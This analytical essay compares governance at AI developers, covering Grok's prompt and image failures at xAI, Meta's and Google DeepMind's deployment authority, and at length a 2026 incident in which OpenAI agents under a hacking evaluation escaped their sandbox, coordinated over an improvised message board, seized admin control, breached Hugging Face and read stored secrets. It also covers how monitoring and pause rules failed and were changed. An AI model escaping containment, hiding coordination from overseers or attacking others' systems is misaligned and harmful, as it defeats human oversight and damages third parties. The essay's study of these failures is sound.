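Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has claimed Anthropic's governance has never come under real strain. He works for a competitor whose governance failed publicly, which is a reason to check the claim but not to dismiss it.

The dispute with the Pentagon strained Anthropic but did not test its governance, because the executives, the founders and the trust all seem to have been on the same side, as often happens when a threat comes from outside. OpenAI's crisis in 2023 did test its governance, because the directors disagreed with nearly everyone else. Nobody has reported a decision at Anthropic that Amodei wanted and the trust or its directors blocked.

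The listing is better evidence against Achiam's argument. Investors often demand control in return for this much money, and Anthropic raised it without giving up the trust. By contrast, an expert quoted by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen their agreement should its structure get in the way of a listing. But Anthropic's investors were buying into a fast-growing business under its founders, who kept just over half the general votes. The sale shows that investors will accept having little control, but it is much weaker evidence about whether founders will accept strong trustees.

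Achiam's claim holds for the trust, even though Anthropic's defenders could also argue that the trust, like OpenAI's safety committee, may have influence that outsiders can't see. The change to the pause commitment was a natural occasion for disagreement, and none became public. The claim is too sweeping for the company as a whole.

A real test of the trust would probably begin with Dario Amodei wanting to release a model that the trustees consider too dangerous. They would first advise against it. If he went ahead, they would turn to the directors they had appointed, who could outvote the other three if all four seats were filled and all four agreed. Directors who run large companies might well hesitate to overrule a chief executive on a technical question. The trustees could then replace three of the four freely. Daniela Amodei's committee could put the replacement of the fourth to a vote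 of employees, who would in effect be deciding whether to let the trust hold back a product that many of them had spent a year building.

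## xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind: safety under a founder or parent company

OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a body outside management some power over the board, but xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind have no such body. Founders hold most of the votes in each of these three companies or its parent, and management designed whatever internal checks a model must pass before release.

### Musk's control of xAI

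Elon Musk registered xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary company. A month later he turned it into a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation, with the purpose of having a positive impact on society and the environment. The Decoder reported that Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and to publish a report.

xAI gave up this status in May 2024 without announcing it. In its litigation against OpenAI, it nevertheless described itself as a Nevada benefit corporation from November 2024 until at least May 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's survey of nine developers. The change became widely known that August, when CNBC reported what Nevada's records showed (MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* summarises the story). The lawyers may simply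 have reused an old description, but it was an awkward mistake in a case that accused OpenAI of abandoning its public mission.

Public-benefit status requires little of directors, so the public lost little protection when xAI dropped it. But keeping it would also have burdened xAI very little, so dropping it is a fairly clear sign that Musk dislikes constraints.

SpaceX, which Musk also runs, bought xAI on 2 February 2026 in exchange for shares, valuing xAI at about $250 billion. xAI had bought Musk's social network X the year before. SpaceX accounts for both purchases as deals between companies under common control, meaning Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time.

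SpaceX then sold shares to the public in June. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put Musk's share of the votes after the sale at about 82%. Public investors get one vote per share, while Musk's Class B shares carry ten votes each. Class B holders also elect a majority of the board on their own.

The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter to Musk and his board, objected that this right would last as long as a single Class B share existed. Only Class B holders could remove Musk from the board or as chairman, chief executive and chief technical officer, and he owns most of the Class B shares. The council asked for equal votes, or at least an end to the extra votes after seven years. It also objected to a rule that shareholders need a 3% stake to sue directors on the company's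 behalf. At the roughly $1.25 trillion valuation used in the merger, that is $37.5 billion of shares.

SpaceX also planned to use an exemption from the stock exchange's rule that most directors be independent. International Business Times UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO* lists the finance chief, several venture capitalists, a Google executive and Antonio Gracias among the directors. Gracias founded Valor Equity Partners, one of the creditors SpaceX intended to repay from the share sale, according to Fortune (2026). Musk can remove any of these directors, though they may still give him good advice.

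xAI's safety framework, last updated in August 2025, does nothing to make up for this. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI names nobody who decides on deployment and no body that oversees the decision. It does assign "risk owners" to particular dangers and sets thresholds on benchmark tests, but it also reserves the argument that a model's expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. It also counted no xAI publications on technical safety research relevant to extreme risks, compared with nine from Meta and 40 from Google DeepMind.

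### Four failures of Grok

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has its own app and also answers people publicly on X, so its mistakes are unusually visible. The first three failures below involved its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation.

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok had instructions to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. On 14 May, Grok began answering unrelated questions, including some about baseball, with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. On 8 July, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Around the end of 2025, people began asking it to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs, and it often did.

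| Failure | Cause xAI gave | Time to correction | Remedy | Did it recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political censorship, February 2025 | An employee changed the prompt without asking anyone | Soon after users noticed | xAI reversed the change | Yes, another unauthorised change followed in May |
| "White genocide" replies, May 2025 | An unauthorised change that bypassed review | The same day | Published prompts, stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring | xAI has announced no further unauthorised change, but badly chosen instructions caused trouble again in July |
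| Antisemitic posts, July 2025 | A software update that brought back old instructions | About 16 hours, by xAI's account | xAI suspended Grok's text replies, removed the old code and apologised | Yes, Grok posted Holocaust denial in French that November |
| Sexualised images, early 2026 | At first, the users | 11 days from xAI's first statement to its announcement of new blocks | Limits on who could make images and on editing photographs of real people | The Grok app could still make them a day after the announcement |

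The first unauthorised change protected Musk from criticism, and the second had Grok repeating a claim he had often promoted himself. That doesn't show he ordered either of them. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, attributed the February change to a recent hire from OpenAI who had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. But an employee could make such a change without an order by guessing what the boss would like, and that would also be an effect of leadership.

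It is more damaging that one person could make a change like this twice in three months. After February, an ordinary precaution, such as requiring a second person to approve every edit, would have taken almost no effort. xAI had a review process by May, but somebody bypassed it.

xAI's explanation of the July posts was more technical. The update had restored instructions telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, some of which were extremist. xAI stressed that the underlying model was not at fault. That may be right, but xAI had written the instructions, and a few test questions would probably have exposed the problem before the public did.

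In all three cases xAI acted quickly once people complained. It did much worse at noticing problems before users did.

### The images of early 2026

The image failure was far larger and took longer to fix. The Future of Life Institute cites a count of about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudified" images an hour over one day. Other researchers estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including about 23,000 depicting children. That is about 9,000 images an hour over two weeks, so the two estimates are roughly consistent.

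On 4 January, xAI warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. This put the whole responsibility on users, although xAI had built Grok and decided which requests it would fulfil. Britain's communications regulator opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Probed by UK Over Grok’s Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026). Three days later, xAI announced that it had blocked Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The Guardian found the next day that people could still make such pictures in the separate Grok app and post them on X.

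xAI also restricted image generation to paying customers, as *SpaceX Warns That Grok’s NSFW AI Is Risky Business* (2026) reports. That probably reduced the number of images and made users easier to identify, but on its own it would have turned the abuse into a paid feature.

Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok, according to Satter, Wang and Dastin of Reuters. This doesn't strictly contradict the estimate of 23,000, because the researchers counted sexualised images, which need not show nudity, but it was an evasive answer to the complaint. In March, three teenagers filed a class action alleging that Grok had turned photographs of them into sexual abuse material. SpaceX has said it will defend itself vigorously against such suits. In April, Musk ignored a summons from French prosecutors, whose investigation also covers alleged complicity in distributing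 child sexual abuse material.

Musk cannot easily blame the delay on investors, a rival or a cautious legal department, as a chief executive at another developer might have. Nobody at xAI could have stopped him from switching off image editing on 4 January or dismissed him for it. xAI evidently had the technical ability to impose at least some of the blocks it announced on 15 January. Engineering work may explain some of the delay, but xAI could have disabled the whole feature while it worked on a better fix, as it had done with Grok's text replies in July. A different leader under the same commercial pressure could easily have done so. The image case is therefore better evidence that leadership matters than most of the disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic, where several people shared control.

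xAI had weak incentives to behave differently. On 14 July 2025, six days after the "MechaHitler" posts, it announced a US defence contract worth up to $200 million, though officials had presumably negotiated the contract before the posts appeared. In January 2026, while the image scandal continued, the defence secretary said that Grok would go live inside the Pentagon's network. *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) reports that SpaceX had set aside more than $350 million by August for probable legal costs, including those of the deepfake cases. That is only about half a percent of the $75 billion that SpaceX set out to raise in June.

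### What the published prompts achieved

After the failure in May 2025, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, for which it deserves credit. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none of the prompts for their deployed models. Anthropic publishes prompts for its Claude apps, but not the descriptions of the tools Claude can use.

Publishing the files proved useful within two months. Shortly before the antisemitic posts, xAI had added a line telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. Because the files were public, outsiders could find the line themselves instead of relying on xAI's account of what had changed. They pointed to it as a likely cause, and xAI deleted it.

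Readers of the files still have to trust that xAI is running the same text. The old instructions that xAI later blamed had entered through a different part of the software. The files are also useful only if xAI keeps them current, and when the institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, the latest update was from December. Outsiders would have learned little about the image failure from a system prompt, because the failure depended mostly on what xAI let its image generator produce.

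### Meta's chief AI officer and the man who appoints him

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman and chief executive, and he holds shares with extra votes that give him roughly three-fifths of the total. Outside shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote, but he votes against the proposals and they fail.

In June 2025, Zuckerberg gathered Meta's AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and made Alexandr Wang the company's first chief AI officer (Fortune, 2025). Wang had run Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. The chief AI officer has the most important role in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI.

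Under the framework, research or product teams assess the risk that remains after safeguards, with help from reviewers in other fields where needed. The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk then decides whether to ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. The director carries out the assessments, writes the reports and updates the framework. The chief AI officer supervises the director, provides staff and computing power for this work, and must approve deployment.

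Meta names the people responsible, which xAI does not, and has promised to publish the reasons for its deployment decisions. But Wang, who approves models, also runs the division that builds them, and the director who might object works for him. Wang can release a model even if the director thinks it too dangerous. Meta's board oversees compliance in general, but the framework gives it no stated power over a particular launch, and the Future of Life Institute found no provision for an audit.

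Zuckerberg has no role in this procedure, though he can replace Wang at any time. Court filings in a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, unsealed in January 2026, allege that he personally approved letting minors use AI companions for romantic and sexual conversations, despite repeated warnings from Meta's integrity staff. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone accused the state of "cherrypicking documents". A jury later decided that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and had put children at risk, and ordered it to pay $375 million, according to the Future of Life Institute. The verdict doesn't establish what Zuckerberg approved, however. It concerned Meta's platforms, and before the trial Meta had asked the court to exclude any mention of AI chatbots.

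If the allegation is true, better testing would not have helped, because Meta's staff had already recognised the danger and told the right person. The warning failed because he disagreed with it.

### The case against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, published a critical memoir, *Careless People*, in 2025. When she left the company, she had signed a non-disparagement agreement, which bars a current or former employee from criticising the company. Meta took her to arbitration for breaching it. An emergency ruling prohibited her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. In June 2026, her lawyer said he could not promote the book either.

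Meta has called the book false and defamatory. She also signed a contract, and companies are entitled to enforce those. But an emergency arbitrator rules before hearing the full case, so the order doesn't settle whether the book is accurate. If Meta's only concern were false statements, it could have sued for defamation and tried to prove them false, whereas a non-disparagement agreement also covers true criticism.

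Little of Wynn-Williams's book concerns frontier AI, but her case matters here because Meta's safety staff can see what happened to her. Meta's framework promises protection from retaliation to employees who report dangers in good faith, and Meta is working on further protocols for AI risks. But the Future of Life Institute, which scores companies on whether they explicitly state that non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing, gave Meta no points, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each got most of the available points. A Meta employee who has read both the promise and the news about Wynn-Williams may reasonably decide to keep quiet, especially about a problem they can't yet prove. Meta could fix much of this by publicly exempting safety concerns from every non-disparagement agreement it has signed.

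### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind has more internal bodies than xAI or Meta, and outsiders know less about which one makes the decisions. Google's safety framework, updated in April 2026, allows an external deployment only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. If a model has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels, the assessment includes reviewing a safety case.

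Google says that bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council may review and approve its response plans. The AGI Safety Council also periodically reviews how the company is carrying out the framework. Google describes responsibilities as "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", with procedures for escalating disputes.

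Google's published framework doesn't make those responsibilities clear, though employees may well understand them. It offers the councils as examples and doesn't specify which one is "appropriate" for a given model. It also doesn't identify a final decision-maker, an executive in charge of risk or a board committee. The Future of Life Institute therefore concluded that it was unclear which body could halt a deployment independently of executives. A council has only an advisory role if the chief executive can overrule it or take the decision to a friendlier council.

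On a generous reading, Google's rule is stricter than OpenAI's because it bars a model's release until a governance body accepts the risk, while OpenAI's framework lets the chief executive reject the advisory group's recommendation. Google could show whether that reading is correct, without revealing trade secrets, by naming the body and stating who can overrule it.

Google's record on military work offers some evidence about who holds authority in practice. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the terms ruled out military and surveillance uses of its technology. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and at least a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out weapons.

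In February 2025, Google removed that section of its principles. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, co-wrote the post defending the change, arguing that democracies should lead in AI for national security. In April 2026, about 600 employees, many of them from DeepMind, asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, not to deepen the company's work with the Pentagon. Within days, news outlets reported a deal to use Google's Gemini models on classified military networks.

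Pichai ran Google on both occasions, so a change of chief executive can't explain the different outcomes. Fewer people signed the second letter, and Google had dismissed more than 50 employees in 2024 after protests over a contract with Israel, which may have discouraged others. By 2026 Google's main competitors were also selling to the Pentagon. The comparison is one of the better cases for the view that circumstances matter more than leaders. It also shows that a promise made when a company is sold can lapse once the founder stops insisting on it.

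### Who could stop a launch the top executive wanted

Nobody inside xAI has the formal power to stop Musk. Key engineers could refuse to work or threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, but they would need to act together and soon. Otherwise, any check on him has to come from outside the company. During the image scandal, US lawmakers demanded that Apple and Google remove Grok and X from their app stores, which would have cut off many users quickly. Regulators can also act, though usually after a release.

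At Meta, the framework allows Wang to refuse to approve a model that Zuckerberg wants, but Zuckerberg could then replace him or change the framework. Wang is protected mainly by the embarrassment his departure would cause Zuckerberg, who recruited him with great publicity. The director of alignment and risk has much less of this protection. Either might persuade Zuckerberg not to release a model, since he would lose money and reputation in a disaster, but they could not stop him from releasing it.

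At Google DeepMind, Pichai can refuse a launch that Hassabis wants, and one of the councils possibly can too. Pichai answers to Alphabet's board, which Larry Page and Sergey Brin can replace if they vote together. Google therefore has more people above the head of its AI laboratory than either xAI or Meta has, and none of them needs to overcome opposition from investors first. But they work for the parent company and may intervene for reasons unrelated to safety. If Hassabis wanted to hold back a model that Google needed for its search business, Pichai could overrule him just as easily.

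## OpenAI's response when its models broke into Hugging Face

The power to block a launch is little use in an accident until the people who hold it know that something has gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the intrusion to realise that its own models were responsible, although some of its staff had noticed related behaviour in May.

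OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI can find and exploit software weaknesses. It ran the test without the safeguards in its public products to measure the models' full abilities. Much of the activity came from an experimental model that only a few researchers used and that OpenAI never intended to release. The models ran as agents, separate copies that each used software tools to work on a task. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and prevent them from communicating with one another.

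### Eight weeks from first sighting to disclosure

OpenAI published the fullest account of its own conduct, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on 26 August 2026. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research environment. On-call staff traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, found that the agents were using an internal service as a message board and as a way to move through the network, and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

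The agents kept using the service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The next day responders opened a security incident and found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the routes the agents had found and brought up a rebuilt version within hours. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC) agents were on the internet again.

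The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July OpenAI's security tool raised another alert. While investigating it on 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its own agents were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

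OpenAI's monitoring never detected the breach of Hugging Face. The alert of 19 July concerned a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, and staff discovered the Hugging Face breach while investigating that attack. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role only when Hugging Face followed up on the server name.

### How long detection took

How long OpenAI took to detect the harmful activity depends on when the activity began and what counts as recognising it, and both are debatable. The table lists starting points from OpenAI's report and shows the time from each to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July and to the day staff linked the activity to Hugging Face. The last column counts calendar days because OpenAI didn't give an hour for that link.

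| Starting point | Time | Delay until the alert | Delay until the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known file that an agent left on the internal service | 20 April, 07:59 | 90 days 4 hours | 91 days |
| First message from an agent to other agents | 12 May, 17:06 | 67 days 19 hours | 69 days |
| First unauthorised internet access through the service | 26 May, 18:24 | 53 days 18 hours | 55 days |
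| Agents take administrator control of the service | 26 June, 20:15 | 22 days 16 hours | 24 days |
| Internet access after the repairs | 8 July, 00:06 | 11 days 12 hours | 12 days |
| First confirmed leak of internal data from Hugging Face | 11 July, 04:38 | 8 days 7 hours | 9 days |

The last row is best for comparing OpenAI with other developers, because an intrusion into another company's systems is plainly harmful and has a clear start. By that measure, OpenAI took just over eight days to notice anything and nine to understand the intrusion. Hugging Face, a much smaller company, had found, contained and announced it within five days.

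The delay from 8 July is more informative about OpenAI's management. Staff had just repaired the barrier between the agents and the internet, and it failed again about a day after testing resumed. After that, OpenAI had no control over whose systems the agents would reach, and didn't know it.

However, if recognition only requires that some employee noticed, there was almost no delay. A team saw the internet access in May at about the time it began, 46 days before the breach. In June, 14 days before the breach, an alert reached on-call staff within about a day of the agents' taking administrator control. On this reading, OpenAI detected the problem quickly both times but failed to deal with it for weeks. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), written for security professionals, takes a similar view. Better sensors would have helped,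 but OpenAI had enough information in June to prevent what happened in July.

### Why the sightings did not stop the tests

OpenAI hasn't explained what happened to the May observation. It has said that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents in early July.

The May failure is fairly easy to understand, because researchers see AI models do strange things every day and a model that cheats on a task is a familiar nuisance. OpenAI wrote that this kind of behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A researcher who notices it may not think to call the security team, and a security engineer who hears about it may think it is the researchers' job to handle.

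The failure to pass on what on-call staff learned in June is harder to excuse. They were part of the response operation and had identified the message board eight days before the July incident, yet the people leading the response didn't have that information. A written handover might have been enough to inform them.

The June decision was probably harder because agents in ExploitGym are told to attack software, so an alert about agents probing a network could look like the test working as intended. But the staff had already found that agents were using an internal service in ways nobody had planned. They could have paused the run on 27 June and lost some research time.

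In July the responders did good work on the problem as they saw it, which was a compromised server. They rebuilt it in about five and a half hours, which also happened to wipe the message board, and reported the underlying flaw to the software's vendor on 6 July. But the models had not changed. OpenAI had trained some of them during weeks when attempts to message other agents and reach the internet had succeeded, and it later found through analysis that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. Anyone who knew about May and June would have had reason to ask whether the agents would try again. Based on the July evidence alone, repairing the server seemed to have solved the problem, and testing restarted.

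### What the executives knew

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, writes that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the internet. That is right if a company counts as knowing whatever any of its employees knows, but it doesn't follow that the executives knew.

The best evidence of how OpenAI's executives handled warnings before the breach comes from a New York Times investigation, which The Straits Times republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the breach, two employees emailed top executives with concerns that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The reporters saw messages from this exchange,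 but the claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards comes from the two employees, who spoke anonymously.

| People at OpenAI | What they knew before the breach | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Top executives | Two employees thought the monitoring of tests was inadequate | Emails seen by The New York Times |
| Leaders of the July response | Agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI's report |
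| On-call staff in June | Agents were using a message board and moving through the network | OpenAI's report |
| An internal team in May | An agent was using a message board, and agents were reaching the internet | OpenAI's report |

On this evidence, the executives had a general warning, while the staff below them knew the specific facts. Nobody has shown that Altman or any other senior executive knew before 19 July that agents had escaped onto the internet, so the accusation that they knowingly let this continue is unsupported. A better-founded criticism is that employees pointed out that monitoring was thin, and executives responded with a deadline. OpenAI later named gaps in monitoring among the causes of the breach.

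The danger was foreseeable. According to The Decoder, METR published a report in May 2026 that documented 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from test environments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had given METR access to their most capable internal models for the report. A well-informed executive could have known that spring that agents sometimes escape, and could have asked who was monitoring for escapes.

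OpenAI has not identified the executives who answered the emails. Employees told the Times that president Greg Brockman and chief information security officer Dane Stuckey made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved, as reported in 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). A chief executive can reasonably delegate security, but OpenAI's own framework makes Altman, or a person he chooses, responsible for accepting the risk of its most capable models, and it is hard to judge that risk without following it closely.

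OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He also accepted that the company needed to improve faster, according to 杨 (2026) in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*.

In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) argues that OpenAI should replace its management, and that the board should be liable if it does nothing. The emails justify a serious inquiry into whoever answered them, but not yet replacing all of management, because nobody outside the company knows exactly what the two employees asked for, or whether it would have covered these tests. The answer may come out in legal proceedings. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the week of its August report, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according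 to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

### The monitoring that was not running

Chain-of-thought monitoring automatically checks a model's written reasoning for signs of dangerous or unauthorised behaviour. In July, OpenAI already used it on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but not on the evaluations that led to the breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the technical report, estimates that the company's current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face.

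Before making this estimate, OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour, so it was partly testing them on a case they had been improved to catch. The monitors of early July might have done worse. But the agents were not subtle. One wrote that it was attacking an outside company and that this was "arguably unauthorized", and even a fairly crude monitor should flag a sentence like that.

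Paging staff earlier would have helped only if they had acted on the page. In June, a working tool raised an alert, and staff let the run continue. OpenAI's finding therefore shows that the breach was detectable, but not that OpenAI, as it operated in early July, would have stopped it.

Monitoring takes a lot of computing power, so managers have to choose what to cover first. Before July, OpenAI concentrated on its employees' coding agents. A hacking test with the safeguards switched off was at least as obvious a candidate, because it combined the most dangerous abilities with the fewest restrictions. OpenAI had assumed that the isolated environment would contain the models.

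OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that also took part in the breach, use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning. For models in Astra's class, it requires monitoring whenever they use tools.

### New rules for stopping and restarting

OpenAI's most promising change is the requirement to pause if staff cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no sufficient reason to stop it. To continue under the new rule, they would have needed conclusive evidence that the alarm was false. The alarm was real, as they had just confirmed that agents were misusing an internal service. An engineer who is unsure about an alert now has an instruction that supports stopping, and doesn't have to persuade the team running the experiment.

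On 19 July, the rule could have saved several hours. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. With another 30 minutes to investigate, staff would have had to pause by about 13:03. They began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alarm. This comparison somewhat overstates the rule's benefit, because the rule is tied to chain-of-thought monitoring, while the alert came from a conventional security tool and looked at first like odd account activity. To pause under the rule, staff would have had to recognise the alert as severe.

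OpenAI says it is also writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The rule on restarting may be the most valuable. A duty to pause would not have prevented the mistake of restarting evaluations on 7 July, after the repairs. But someone who had to approve that restart would have had a reason to ask what the agents had been trying to do and whether anyone had seen them do it before. Asking the second question might have led staff to connect the observations from May and June.

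Much of this was still a plan in August. OpenAI was "developing" its triggers for escalation and had not yet defined which teams would respond. It has not published the job titles of the people who can stop or restart a run, or said whether an executive can order them to continue. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether OpenAI is following the rules unless there is another accident.

OpenAI also lacked the technical means to stop everything. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work with the experimental model's family. On 28 July it announced that it had deactivated the model, and the next day it shut down another version from the same family that was still running. OpenAI is building tools to halt evaluations across the company and working on automatic termination for cases where nobody answers a page.

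False alarms may undermine the duty to pause more than bad drafting does. If monitors page staff several times a night and every alarm proves false, staff will get quicker at finding reasons to dismiss alarms. Managers can reduce this by paying for better monitors and never blaming anyone for an unnecessary pause. The pressure the executives described in their reply to the two employees also remains. On-call staff will have effective authority only if their decision to pause stands when it delays a launch.

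OpenAI did make large sacrifices after the breach, including pausing reinforcement learning on its upcoming models. These are better evidence of a changed attitude than any new procedure, although by then OpenAI was under scrutiny from the press, Hugging Face and several state governments.

### How open OpenAI was

OpenAI disclosed its responsibility a day after connecting its models to the breach. It could probably have waited longer. *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026) notes that none of the frontier AI laws in California, Illinois or New York would have required a report. But Hugging Face already had evidence pointing to OpenAI, so OpenAI might not have been able to keep its role secret for long.

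OpenAI's first statement (2026) was prompt but left out a great deal. It appeared under a headline about "partnering" with Hugging Face, called the test environment "highly isolated", and noted that OpenAI's own security team had discovered the activity. It gave no date for that discovery and did not mention May or June. It also described the models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited security teams to apply for access to them. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" (quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*). He has a point about the tone. Some gaps were inevitable two days into the investigation, but OpenAI could have given the date of its own alert without investigating further.

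Bailey asked when OpenAI had first learned of the escape, why it took so long, and which company had alerted the other. At a press event on 23 July, Brockman avoided questions about the incident because the investigation was ongoing, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

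The August report answered most of Bailey's questions. OpenAI deserves credit for it, having disclosed things that a company interested only in its reputation would have left out. The 37-page report has a timeline accurate to the minute and contains embarrassing facts that outsiders could hardly have discovered, above all the May sighting and the decision to let the June run continue. OpenAI wrote in it that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and changed "could" to "should" in that day's summary, which admits fault.

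Some of its other statements were accurate but narrow. On 28 July OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. Readers learned in August that an experimental model from the same family as Astra had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. That doesn't contradict the July statement, but anyone worried about Astra would have wanted to know. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI also left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents.

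OpenAI also allowed an independent investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had planned to spend two days at its offices but spent six, as OpenAI invited them back twice when they found gaps in the data. They received about 1,300 records of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), calls the access an excellent precedent.

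The review independently examined what the agents did, but it did not cover OpenAI's management, internal investigation or planned remedies. OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records came from the last week. OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond the general terms of the engagement, although the reviewers wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also admitted that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about the text. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI later dismissed two researchers who had worked on its investigation, including METR's technical contact, and did not link the dismissals to the incident.

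The public account of who knew what and why nobody stopped the tests depends on OpenAI's own report and employees who talked to the press. The security firm CrowdStrike checked key findings, but it worked for OpenAI's lawyers. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which Paul Christiano joined two weeks after the report, oversaw the company's review and is in the best position to question the executives. An AI developer probably shouldn't get to choose which days before an incident investigators can examine, just as an airline would not get to make that choice after a crash.

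### Whether other leaders would have done better

Commercial pressure explains part of the failure. The security executive Joshua Saxe told the Times OpenAI's security was about what he would expect of a laboratory that had grown astonishingly fast and cared more about beating competitors than protecting its infrastructure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and persistent critic of the company, blamed poor security and careless training, but added that other AI companies were not much better. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models attacked outside systems during testing. Any chief executive who had expanded OpenAI that quickly would have struggled to keep track of what its staff knew.

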